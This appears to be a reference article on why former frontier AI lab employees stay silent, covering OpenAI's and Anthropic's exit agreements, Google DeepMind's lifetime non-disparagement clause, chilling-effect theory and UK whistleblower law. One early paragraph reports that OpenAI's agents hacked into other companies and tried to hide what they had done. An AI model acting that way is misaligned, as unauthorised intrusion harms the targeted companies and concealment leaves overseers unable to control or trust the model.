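# Fear of retaliation among former AI company employees and its effect on public criticism

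## What former AI employees know and what can keep them quiet

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. People who leave these companies have knowledge that outsiders cannot check, and some use it to criticise their former employer in public. Others say little or nothing, even after the company has dropped the contract term that forbade them to criticise it. The usual explanation is fear of retaliation. Other explanations are money, legal duties, career plans and friendship, and some people may have no complaint.

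### What a lab keeps private

In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs wrote that the companies hold back information about what their systems can and cannot do, whether their protective measures are adequate, and how likely they think various harms are (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). The employees wrote that the companies had only weak duties to share any of this with governments and none to share it with civil society.

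The signatories were arguing for a cause, but researchers who did not share their position found much the same gap. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) described "systemic opacity" in the industry. They named four areas where outsiders lack information: how companies acquire training data, how they handle safety and security, how they test models before release, and how the models affect the world afterwards.

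KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that over the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods, hacked into other companies and tried to hide what they had done. With OpenAI's permission, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined internal records of the most serious attack, on the software company Hugging Face. A company can also withdraw such permission.

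Promises are hard to check for a similar reason. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would give outside evaluators more access, but it is mostly staff who can see whether that work goes ahead. Internal disputes are even harder to see from outside, and published test scores don't reveal them. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said that before she left, the organisation was growing more siloed and it was getting harder to influence the direction of the technology (The Standard, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*, 2026).

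Former employees have seen how a company works from the inside and no longer have a job there to lose. All four signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while six of the eight listed only as former employees signed openly. The thirteenth, Neel Nanda, had left Anthropic for Google DeepMind and also signed openly. A self-selected group of thirteen is weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if leaving removes some of the risk. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date, so someone who left in 2024 has no first-hand knowledge of how the lab tested a model in 2026.

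Some current and former employees do speak publicly. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected video statements from current and former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, who appeared under their own names. The Standard reported that one of them, Nanda of DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more. His estimate is a judgment about the technology in general and discloses nothing about what happens inside DeepMind.

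### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

People often confuse two contract terms that limit what a former employee may say. A confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing non-public information, whether or not the disclosure is critical of the company. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing the company, even when the criticism is true and relies only on public information.

A former employee who tells a journalist that an unreleased model did very well on an internal biology test breaks her confidentiality agreement, even though she is praising the company. If a colleague counts the release dates in the company's press statements and writes that it is shipping models recklessly fast, he reveals nothing confidential, but he would breach a non-disparagement clause if he had signed one.

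Real cases follow the same division. Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, revealed how millions of Facebook profiles ended up in a system for targeting voters. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, counts him among the first and few technology whistleblowers to risk liability under a nondisclosure agreement. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC in October 2026 that she had resigned from Google over its growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. The contracts she cited were already public, so her risk came instead from a clause that barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

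The headline of The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* (2026) called the DeepMind clause a non-disclosure agreement. The mistake is understandable, because Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who also resigned that month, had found the ban on criticism in a confidentiality agreement.

A company can drop a non-disparagement term and keep a confidentiality term. After OpenAI changed its non-disparagement policy in 2024, former employee Jacob Hilton gave the company credit but said that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" for disclosing information, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. A former employee bound only by confidentiality can call a safety test inadequate, but she may not be free to describe the test, in which case readers have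 to take her word for it.

### Retaliation and the fear of it

Retaliation is harm that a company or its leaders inflict on someone because that person spoke. For an employee, the obvious form is dismissal, but someone who has already left can still face a lawsuit, damaging remarks to a new employer, or trouble over their shares.

Vested equity means shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned. At a private company, holders often cannot sell them until the company organises a sale, called a tender offer, so the company may still control something valuable to employees long after they leave. OpenAI used this control directly when its exit papers made some departing employees choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement and risking the loss of their vested equity, as Engadget reported in *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* (2024).

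Other losses involve no retaliation. A friend who still works at the lab reads the critic's article, gets upset, and stops calling. That may hurt the critic more than a solicitor's letter would, but nobody at the company set out to punish her. If a manager had told the friend to break off contact, it would count as retaliation.

The boundary affects what anyone can do about the problem. Youn (2013), in *The Chilling Effect and the Problem of Private Action*, lists the private reactions that speakers fear, including criticism, boycotts, job loss and violence, and observes that society ordinarily accepts that speech has consequences. People who react to a speaker are often exercising their own freedoms. A law can forbid a company to sue or dismiss a critic, but it could hardly require her friends to remain her friends.

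Fear of retaliation needs different evidence. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ reported their allegation that the company had punished them for outspokenness or for working with outside researchers, and OpenAI's reply that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information. Only evidence about OpenAI's motives can settle that dispute. The three also warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. That could be true even if OpenAI's account is correct, since colleagues who cannot see the evidence may still believe the three were punished for those reasons. However, the warning is second-hand testimony about what others feel, from people in conflict with the company.

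Fear can also exist where no retaliation has occurred. Two DeepMind employees would discuss their contracts only anonymously because they feared action from the company, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* (2026). A threat that silences everyone leads to no lawsuits or cancelled shares, because nobody speaks out. A short list of proven reprisals could therefore mean either that labs are tolerant or that their staff are thoroughly intimidated.

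### The chilling effect

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people withhold lawful speech because they fear the consequences. The idea comes from US law on the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, and took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, partly in cases about loyalty oaths for public employees. In one of these cases, First Amendment Encyclopedia's *chilling effect* recounts, the Supreme Court reasoned that the threat of a sanction may deter people almost as strongly as the sanction itself. In 1965 the Court went further and struck down a postal rule that punished no one but required people to identify themselves to the government if they wanted to receive Communist literature.

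The standard analysis of chilling effects is Schauer (1978), *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) explains how it works. Even a person who is confident that what she wants to say is lawful has to allow for the chance that a court will wrongly disagree, and defending herself costs money even if she wins. If she is rational, she weighs those risks against what she hopes to gain by speaking, and sometimes she stays silent. Schauer accepted that rules against unlawful speech are meant to deter it, but was concerned that they deter lawful speech too.

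The reasoning fits into one line. Let b be what speaking is worth to her, p the chance that the company brings a claim, c the cost of a defence, q the chance that she loses, and L the loss if she does. She stays silent when

b < p × (c + q × L).

In a hypothetical case, a former employee who speaks out faces a 5% chance of a claim, which would bring $150,000 in legal costs and a 10% chance of losing $1 million. Her expected cost of speaking is $12,500. If she were certain to win (q = 0), it would still be $7,500, because she might have to pay to defend herself. A clause that a court would never uphold can therefore keep more than half of its deterrent effect.

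Uncertainty about what a rule forbids makes people avoid things it may allow. A former employee who has promised not to "disparage" a company may not know whether the word covers a dry remark that one round of testing was shorter than the last. She could ask a lawyer or go to court to find out, but it is much easier to drop the remark, along with any others that seem close to breaking the rule. Uncertainty could also lead people to say things that the rule does forbid, and some of the economic literature that Penney cites allows for carelessness as well as excess caution. But the public receives most of the benefit of a former employee's warning while she bears all of the consequences, so the rule ends up suppressing speech it permits as well as speech it forbids.

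Former employees can be unsure whether a clause will be enforced even when its scope seems clear. Kirsch said that his DeepMind clause "forbids any criticism forever", but he and his colleagues could not know whether Google would ever enforce it, or whether a court would let it.

Penney criticizes this theory. Experiments in psychology suggest that people seldom perform the calculation Schauer describes, and many do not know the law well enough to fear it. Studies of legal deterrence tend to find small effects or none, but much of that research concerns criminal law and people who have never read the statute. A researcher who has signed a document and knows what her shares are worth is much closer to Schauer's calculating speaker. Penney thinks chilling effects come largely from conformity, because people who are unsure how to behave follow what they take to be the norm around them. On that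 account, a chill changes what people say as well as whether they speak. Norton (2025) likewise writes in *Fear and Free Speech* that fearful speakers express themselves less or differently. A departing employee who thanks everyone and mentions "differences over direction" may be self-censoring, choosing to soften what she could say, or she may mean every word.

Constitutional doctrine gives AI employees little direct help, because the First Amendment restrains governments and the labs are private companies. *Chill* (2026), an article in the Texas Law Review, shows that the Supreme Court has never settled what a person must prove to claim that a law has chilled speech. In *Laird v. Tatum*, the Court turned away people who objected to Army surveillance because a "subjective" chill was not enough. In *Meese v. Keene*, it heard a film exhibitor's case because he could point to probable damage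 to his reputation and his chances of re-election. *Chill* finds the two decisions hard to reconcile. The distinction is still useful for judging evidence about the labs, because "people are scared", as Liguori put it, is weaker evidence than a specific clause with a specific sum attached.

### How a legal threat fades

A contractual threat can weaken in four ways. The company may withdraw the term, either by releasing people who have already signed it or by leaving it out of later contracts. The company may announce that it will not enforce the term, though the term remains in the signed document. The law may void all or part of the term. Or the term may expire, if it has an end date.

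DeepMind's non-disparagement clause bound employees for life, but on 30 October 2026 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that contracts for new hires no longer extended the ban beyond employment, IBTimes UK reported, but existing contracts did not change. Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 already made the clause void insofar as it would stop a protected disclosure, which is a report that the law shields because of its content and its recipient. Such a report has to concern failures like crimes, breaches of legal duty or dangers to health and safety, so a moral objection to a lawful military contract might not qualify.

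So a new recruit and a researcher who signed in 2024 could work together but have different rights. The researcher has Google's assurance that it will not act, but Google could change its mind. A statute also covers some of what he might want to say, though he may have to go to court to rely on it. Sullivan, in *The Puzzling Persistence of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, argues that employers keep using void terms because employees do not know the terms are void or will not spend the money to prove it. One DeepMind employee took a similar view of the lifetime ban, saying that if Google could not enforce it, the point was "to basically intimidate people".

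Knowing that a clause is unenforceable does not fully remove its effect. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) studied noncompetes, which bar people from working for a rival. They found that employees tend to believe even clearly unenforceable noncompetes are binding. Employees' beliefs shifted when the researchers told them whether their noncompetes were enforceable, but the unenforceable ones still seemed to influence decisions about taking a new job. The same is likely true of bans on criticism, though these may affect people differently from noncompetes.

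Even when a legal threat has gone completely, former employees can have other reasons to keep quiet. They may still have unsold shares or confidentiality duties, and they may know of colleagues who lost their jobs. They may also want to protect their prospects in a small industry, their friendships with people still at the lab, and a reputation for discretion that their next employer may value.

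## Exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the silence after their withdrawal

In May 2024 OpenAI dropped a lifelong ban on criticism that it had included in its exit agreements for years. Several hundred people may have signed it. Very few of them spoke up afterward, or even mentioned that they were free to, which suggests that the ban was not the main thing keeping them quiet. Some of those few explained publicly why they had hesitated, and their explanations are unusually direct evidence about why people who leave a lab keep silent.

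### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI long paid its staff partly in share-like profit participation units (PPUs), and many employees earned more from these than from their salaries. The papers they signed on joining required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including vested ones. A general release normally waives the departing employee's legal claims against the company, so even a recruit who read the requirement closely had little reason to expect anything more.

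On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

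The threat of losing equity got departing employees to sign an agreement they were then barred from mentioning, which kept recruits from learning what they would face when they left. A recruit who knew could have asked for different terms before joining, while she still had other offers.

Five days later Vox published leaked documents that showed how OpenAI obtained the signatures. In two cases the exit documents expired after seven days, although the onboarding documents allowed 60. One person asked for another week to review them, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". When a third declined to sign and went to a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity units and warned instead that he might be unable to sell them. Chambord Benton-Hayes,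 a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Most departing employees signed the exit agreement. They might have only a week to decide, and refusing put their equity at risk even if they had not criticised anyone.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and Altman's apology

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI without signing the exit agreement. He wrote that he quit because he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than people). Piper reported that Kokotajlo had publicly confirmed that he gave up what would probably have become a huge sum by not signing.

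Kokotajlo's refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI and talk about its exit papers, but documents he had signed on joining still limited what he could say, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*. The refusal may have cost him less than he expected, because OpenAI later insisted that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units. But when he refused, he believed the money was gone, and the company's papers had given him good reason to.

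On 18 May, the day after Piper's first article, Sam Altman apologised on social media. He acknowledged a provision about "potential equity cancellation", said OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

The documents that Vox published on 22 May make this harder to believe. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity. Under those papers, a former employee who did not sign a general release within 60 days would lose vested units, and the company could, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it dismissed. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter to departing staff demanding a signature within 60 days, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement. Kwon told employees that the provision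 dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Altman's signature proves that he approved the power to cancel units thirteen months before he apologised, but not that he had read the clause or knew staff were using it to obtain lifelong silence. Chief executives often sign documents that their lawyers have drafted. But this clause was unusual and somebody had to ask for it, and OpenAI did not answer directly when Vox asked how it had got into the papers without Altman's knowledge. His denial could still be true, but it would require considerable inattention from the company's leaders. This mattered to former employees because the same executives were now asking them to rely on a new promise.

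### What OpenAI promised on 23 May

OpenAI sent that promise to former employees on 23 May 2024 and showed it to current ones. According to CNBC, which saw the message, the company wrote that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, vested units, whether or not the person had signed. It also promised not to enforce other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms the person might have agreed to. Non-solicitation terms forbid former staff to recruit old colleagues or, in some versions, to approach clients. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

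Under a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the person who left. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. Piper later wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the exceptions included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, guessed that the group consisted of those who first left OpenAI for Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. They may have wanted the company's promise not to criticise them. But even a small group like this would include some of the people best placed to describe how OpenAI's leadership made decisions.

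The message also left the legal position of ordinary signatories unclear, partly because OpenAI did not send everyone the same wording. It told some people that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which covers the whole document but only states an intention. It released others only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR and a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties. She did not know what legal status an email from one party had.

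Confidentiality duties stayed in place, and OpenAI kept control over who could take part in share sales. In its report, Vox called on the company to promise never to exclude anyone from those sales for refusing to sign or for criticising it.

### Counting the people who said they were free

A week after the message, the pseudonymous LessWrong user aysja (2024) used *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* to try to find out who was still under the ban. The title refers to a way some internet companies have signalled that they received a secret surveillance order. A company posts a statement that it has never received one, and removes the statement if it does. Attentive readers can then infer that an order arrived, without the company disclosing it. In aysja's version, former OpenAI employees who were free to criticise the company would say so, which would make the silence of the others more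 noticeable.

The post used an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff, compiled partly with data from AI Watch, a site that tracks people working in the field. It put the number who might have signed at over 500, of whom three had publicly reported a release. A later version raised the three to five, or about 1%. The post concluded that OpenAI had probably not sent the message to everyone.

Both numbers in that fraction are uncertain. The 500 comes from counting former OpenAI employees and assuming that most of them signed because the pressure was so great. The first version named nine people in leading policy or safety-testing jobs who might be bound. Three of them, Chris Painter, Geoffrey Irving and Remco Zwetsloot, then reported that they had never signed. One commenter had already noticed that Irving criticised OpenAI openly during the fight over Altman's dismissal in November 2023, which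 would have been odd if he were under a lifelong ban on criticising the company. The error in the 500 matters less than it first appears to, because even if a third of the whole list had never signed, five would be only 1.5% of the remaining 330 or so signatories.

The five is a bigger problem. It counts people who were released *and* said so in public. Let N be the number of signatories, r the share whom OpenAI had released, and s the share of released people who announced it. The expected count is

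N × r × s.

With 500 signatories and a count of five, r × s must be about 1%, where r is the share of signatories released and s is the share of those released who announced it. OpenAI might have released everyone, with one in a hundred announcing it, or released one in ten, with one in ten of those announcing it. The count would be five in both cases, so estimating r or s requires other evidence.

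The first count came only seven days after the message, and a person who needed to consult a lawyer or wanted time to think could easily have taken longer. A former employee may also criticise the company without ever mentioning her release. The tally measures how many people announced a change in their contracts, which is at best an indirect sign of how many felt able to speak.

### Why released employees did not announce it

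Several released employees explained themselves in the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. One, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email lifting the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. This person wanted to acknowledge the release publicly, but realised that the email had not lifted the duty to keep the agreement secret, so mentioning the release would have revealed that the agreement existed. The former employee wrote to the company's human resources department for permission and commented only after getting it.

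Nobody had threatened the 2017 employee, who had no equity to lose and admitted to being perhaps "unusually cautious or pedantic". The obstacle was a badly drafted release and a wish to keep a promise. This probably kept few others quiet, because people who left after 2019 generally received the broader wording, in which OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. The employee conceded that the difficulty might not apply to these later leavers.

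Barnes said she had signed the agreement but assumed that it did not cover reasonable or factual criticism, because it seemed absurd that OpenAI could sue her for a true statement. She had sold all her equity the year before to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, and was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take it back. As far as she could recall, worry about financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She thought that if signing had influenced her, it was because she wanted labs to see her as someone who kept agreements and could be trusted with confidential information.

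Barnes also wrote that many researchers and lab employees, herself included, had felt unable to share their criticisms honestly beyond a small circle. She attributed this mainly to confidentiality agreements, the informal ways in which labs can make life harder for a critic or the critic's colleagues, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts instead of campaigners. In her explanation, fear comes more from the labs' informal power than from the contract. On her account, removing the non-disparagement clause would leave most of the restraint in place.

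Hilton, who had been under one of the agreements until shortly before he commented and still had a financial interest in OpenAI, offered four reasons why so few people had announced their release. Some legal ambiguity remained, and the company had other ways to retaliate. Some people were taking their time. Most did not want to attach their names to a controversy, and most did not want to disparage their former employer, so the release did not seem important to them. Only the legal ambiguity and the risk of retaliation clearly involve fear of the company, and Hilton did not claim to know how many people each reason applied to. He signed the *Right to Warn* letter under his own name that June.

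These first-hand accounts are better evidence than an outsider's guess about motives, but they come from people who were willing to comment on a public forum. A former employee too frightened to confirm her release would also have been too frightened to explain her silence, so the comments probably understate fear.

### Whether OpenAI withdrew the contract widely

Hilton thought that OpenAI had already retracted the contract and that most of the concern was now moot. Another commenter doubted this because so few people had reported being released. Piper then said she was "quite confident" that the retraction was wide. About half a dozen former employees had talked to her before the message went out, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. Many more had since told her the same. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and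 heard nothing. Those who had signed earlier did not always get an email, but in every case she knew of, OpenAI released them when they asked.

Piper had information that the public count lacked. She personally knew of more released people than the post had found, so a low public count was compatible with a wide release. She also said that the overwhelming majority of people who received the email had made no immediate public comment, so s in the formula was small. Her contacts were not a random sample, since they had all been willing to talk to a reporter. She answered that they belonged to no identifiable group that OpenAI could have singled out for release, and that she would probably have heard, at least anonymously, from anyone the company had passed over.

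The doubters then argued more narrowly that OpenAI might have released most people but left out a few important ones, whom a sample like Piper's could miss. Piper thought this unlikely, because the company would gain little from it and would struggle to keep it secret when it was already facing so much criticism. Her argument is persuasive for ordinary staff but weaker for very senior people, some of whom OpenAI had openly excluded through the exception for mutual clauses.

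The doubters were most troubled by the silence of former employees who now worked on AI policy or tested models for danger, some of them in senior posts at the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. The first version of aysja's post had counted at least 12 in policy and six in safety evaluation. A secret promise not to criticise OpenAI would be a serious problem in such a job, so anyone released from that promise would have had a strong reason to say so.

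Hilton disagreed, arguing that people in those jobs usually avoid attacking any single company so as not to look partisan, and that several of the jobs required them to give up their equity anyway. He also thought the post had misread the contract. One clause forbade employees to "interfere with OpenAI's relationship" with staff, suppliers or investors. aysja took this to cover almost anything that might make the company less valuable, which could include supporting a regulation, while Hilton read it as a ban on poaching business relationships. A note added to the post on 1 June said that he might be right.

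The agreement made signatories liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", but careful readers disagreed about what would trigger that liability. A policy adviser who read the clause as aysja did would have had far more to fear than one who read it as Hilton or Barnes did.

Outsiders could not tell whether the agreement had influenced anyone's work. One commenter said that proof would be a case where someone in a position of trust made a bland public statement about OpenAI and was later found to have withheld something bad because of the non-disparagement clause. But an ordinary confidentiality agreement would usually explain the same omission. Another commenter replied, in effect, that proof was the wrong standard, because an official could truthfully swear that the agreement had never affected her judgement and a sensible outsider would still have no reason to believe her. Readers can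 allow for a conflict of interest they know about, but the secrecy term had hidden this one.

### Anthropic's agreements

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, then wrote that Anthropic had also asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. An Anthropic employee replied that his own contract contained no such terms. His reply did not rule out Habryka's claim, which could still be true of exit papers that employees do not see until they leave. OpenAI's current staff had also been unaware of their company's exit papers.

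Neel Nanda then confirmed that he had signed such an agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months. The company had paid him cash to sign and had not threatened any pay he had already earned. He had no equity. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing. Once the discussion began, he asked Anthropic to release him, and it lifted both the ban on criticism and the ban on disclosing it.

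Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the company's behalf that it had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that the company now accepted that this routine use conflicted with its mission, and that it had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June 2024. That date was nine days after OpenAI's message to its former staff, which suggests that the scandal at OpenAI prompted the change.

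McCandlish's first statement gave the impression that some agreements had only been unclear about whether people could mention them. A released signatory objected that the secrecy term had been "very explicit". McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic did not deny having offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and said that everyone who had signed one was now free to say so, whatever the document said. McCandlish added that anyone with concerns could write to the human resources department, and that the company would continue to honour its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements.

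Anthropic offered Nanda extra money for his silence, and he could have refused it and kept everything he had earned, whereas OpenAI's staff stood to lose pay that was already theirs. In both cases, the public could not tell a former employee who had no complaints from one who had promised not to voice them.

Anthropic allowed people who had signed an agreement to say so. This resolved the difficulty faced by the OpenAI employee from 2017, who was free to criticise but unsure about admitting that a ban had ever existed. The permission did not lift the ban itself, however, and Anthropic released Nanda from his because he asked.

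## Clauses a company says it will not enforce

In 2026 Google promised researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain that if they left, it would not enforce the lifelong ban on criticism in their contracts, but it did not remove the ban. OpenAI had also promised some of its former staff that it would not enforce such a ban. Google's offer gave the researchers less than Anthropic had given Nanda.

A ban that a company says it will not enforce can still keep people quiet for the reasons Schauer gave. Signers also cannot know whether the company's lawyers will want to enforce it in five years.

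### How the DeepMind clause came to light

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power more efficiently through electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working in April 2026, the day after Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon, by combining sick leave with holiday. Her last day was 20 October. *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (Virgilio, 2026) reports that she published her resignation letter on her website, with a note that she spoke for herself, not for Google. She told the BBC the next day that "in principle" she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life.

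By then she had already done so. Her letter called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea", and a week later she told the broadcaster Democracy Now! that Google was "complicit in a genocide" in Gaza. The clause would cover both remarks. HR NEWS notes in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* that Israel rejects the charge of genocide and that Google rejects the premise that its technology is harming civilians.

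Andreas Kirsch posted the wording of his own clause on X on the day of Liguori's BBC interview. He had signed it in 2024 and pointed out that it made no exception for protected disclosures. IBTimes UK reports that Kirsch had already complained about the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September, but saw no result. Nine days after he and Liguori went public, Google told staff that it would not enforce the ban against employees who leave.

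The timing suggests that publicity prompted Google's change after the internal complaint had failed to. Breese (2026), in *'Nice face of the devil'*, credits Liguori's resignation with a "U-turn" by Google on silencing former staff. Google may already have been planning part of the change, since its spokesperson said only that it had "recently" updated the terms for new hires. "U-turn" also overstates a change that left every existing contract as it was.

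Liguori's interview prompted other British staff to reread their contracts, and some found the same clause. Those who did had evidently forgotten it or never noticed it, so it can't have been what kept them quiet until then. The publicity may even have made them afraid when the contract alone had not. The clause could still have affected them later, because a company can remind employees of their obligations when they resign.

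The clause did not stop Liguori or Kirsch, but people who resign on principle are the hardest to deter. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, left in June 2026 and published a blog post in July. NDTV's *'Ashamed To Work'* quotes him as writing that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign the Pentagon deal and had "largely ignored" his warnings. Turner may never have signed the clause, which was found in British contracts. All three quit over the issue they wanted to discuss. A researcher who left for a better offer and has moderate doubts about safety testing has much less reason to take a legal risk.

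### What the assurance is worth

DeepMind staff told The Washington Post that Google should remove the clause from existing contracts too. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* explains that they want a clear legal guarantee. Both it and Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) point out that a promise not to use the clause does not give them one.

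English law gives the assurance some force through promissory estoppel, a doctrine the judge Alfred Denning revived in the *High Trees* case of 1947. Someone who clearly promises not to enforce a contractual right may be unable to go back on the promise if the other side has relied on it and going back would be unfair. A researcher who left DeepMind in November 2026 and relied on the assurance when criticising Google could use this as a defence.

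However, the doctrine usually suspends a right without ending it, so Google could probably give notice that it would enforce the clause against future remarks. The researcher would also have to prove what Google promised. The executive spoke to staff internally, and a former employee may have no copy of the message. Spider's Web reports that Google has said publicly that it does not enforce such restrictions against former employees. That statement would help her, but a signed release would be simpler and safer.

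The ban's lifelong duration matters more to some critics than to others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year that Google abandons its assurance, perhaps after a change of management or a bitter public dispute. The chance that this happens at least once in a thirty-year career is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

The risk from any single remark is much lower. A claim for breach of contract in England must normally start within six years, and the chance that the company reverses its position in that time is about 11%. Even then, estoppel might protect a remark made before the reversal. A former employee who gives one interview and returns to research therefore has fairly little to fear. The 45% matters to someone who wants to spend a career writing about AI policy, because she would need the assurance to last as long as she kept writing.

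Google could remove this risk with a short document releasing existing signatories, and its statement did not explain why it had not done so. The reason may be administrative, since the wording may differ between contracts and some of the ban applies only during employment. Google may instead want to keep the option of using the clause against a particularly damaging critic, and staff cannot tell which is true.

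Google has a case for some restraint on criticism. Spider's Web observes that criticising an employer does not make an employee impartial. She may misjudge a risk, lack the business context or simply oppose a lawful decision. But readers can weigh her criticism against Google's reply, and without the clause Google could still rely on its confidentiality agreements and libel law. Google also says it has channels for raising concerns safely and policies against "retaliation of any kind", but those channels are for employees, so they are little use to someone who has left and wants to address the public.

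The dispute continued after Google's statement of 3 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration at DeepMind two days later. On 9 November, the headline of Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) still described employees as fighting the clause. Reports up to then mentioned no amendment to existing contracts. Wilkins called the ban a "legally-binding censorship regime", which is an overstatement because British law had already made part of it void.

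### What section 43J voids

Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a ban on criticism only as far as the ban would prevent a protected disclosure. It applies to any agreement between a worker and an employer, including one that settles a dispute, and it covers former workers. Kirsch's clause did not need to mention protected disclosures for the statute to apply, but a researcher who read only the contract would not know about the exception.

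A disclosure must convey information to be protected. In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal gave the example of a hospital worker, who conveys information if she says that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks and that used needles are lying around, but makes an allegation if she says only that the hospital is breaking health and safety rules. The Court of Appeal softened this distinction in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* in 2018, holding that an allegation can also be information if it contains enough specific facts.

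The worker must also reasonably believe, even if mistakenly, that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a failure listed in the Act. These failures include crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to someone's health or safety, environmental damage, and the concealment of any of these.

Much criticism of AI companies fails one of these tests. Liguori wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would "have a net positive impact on society". This is a considered judgement, but it contains no specific fact. The same is true if a researcher says that her lab is moving too fast, or that its leaders care more about rivals than about safety. If she says that the lab released a model after its own testers found that the model could help someone make a pathogen, she is giving information about a danger to health, and her case is much stronger.

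Kirsch's criticism is harder to classify. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI and had little view of how it was deploying it. Those are factual claims, but Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that the contract permits "any lawful government purpose", and selling software on those terms does not obviously breach a legal duty. Kirsch also said that current models were "not robust enough" for classified military work. He could argue that such models endanger people's safety, but a court would have to accept that the facts he disclosed tended to show it.

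Liguori's remark about genocide at least concerns a crime. The Act covers failures outside Britain and allows a worker to tell someone facts they already know, so she could still qualify even though Google's Israeli contract was public. But she would need facts that tended to show the crime, and a reasonable belief that they did.

The Act also makes it easier to report to an employer or a regulator than to a journalist. A worker who goes to the press must usually believe that what she says is substantially true, act reasonably in the circumstances, and not act for personal gain. She must also normally have raised the matter internally or with a regulator first, or have good reason to expect reprisals or a cover-up if she did. Looser rules apply to exceptionally serious failures. A researcher who has only told her manager informally that she is uneasy may not have met the conditions.

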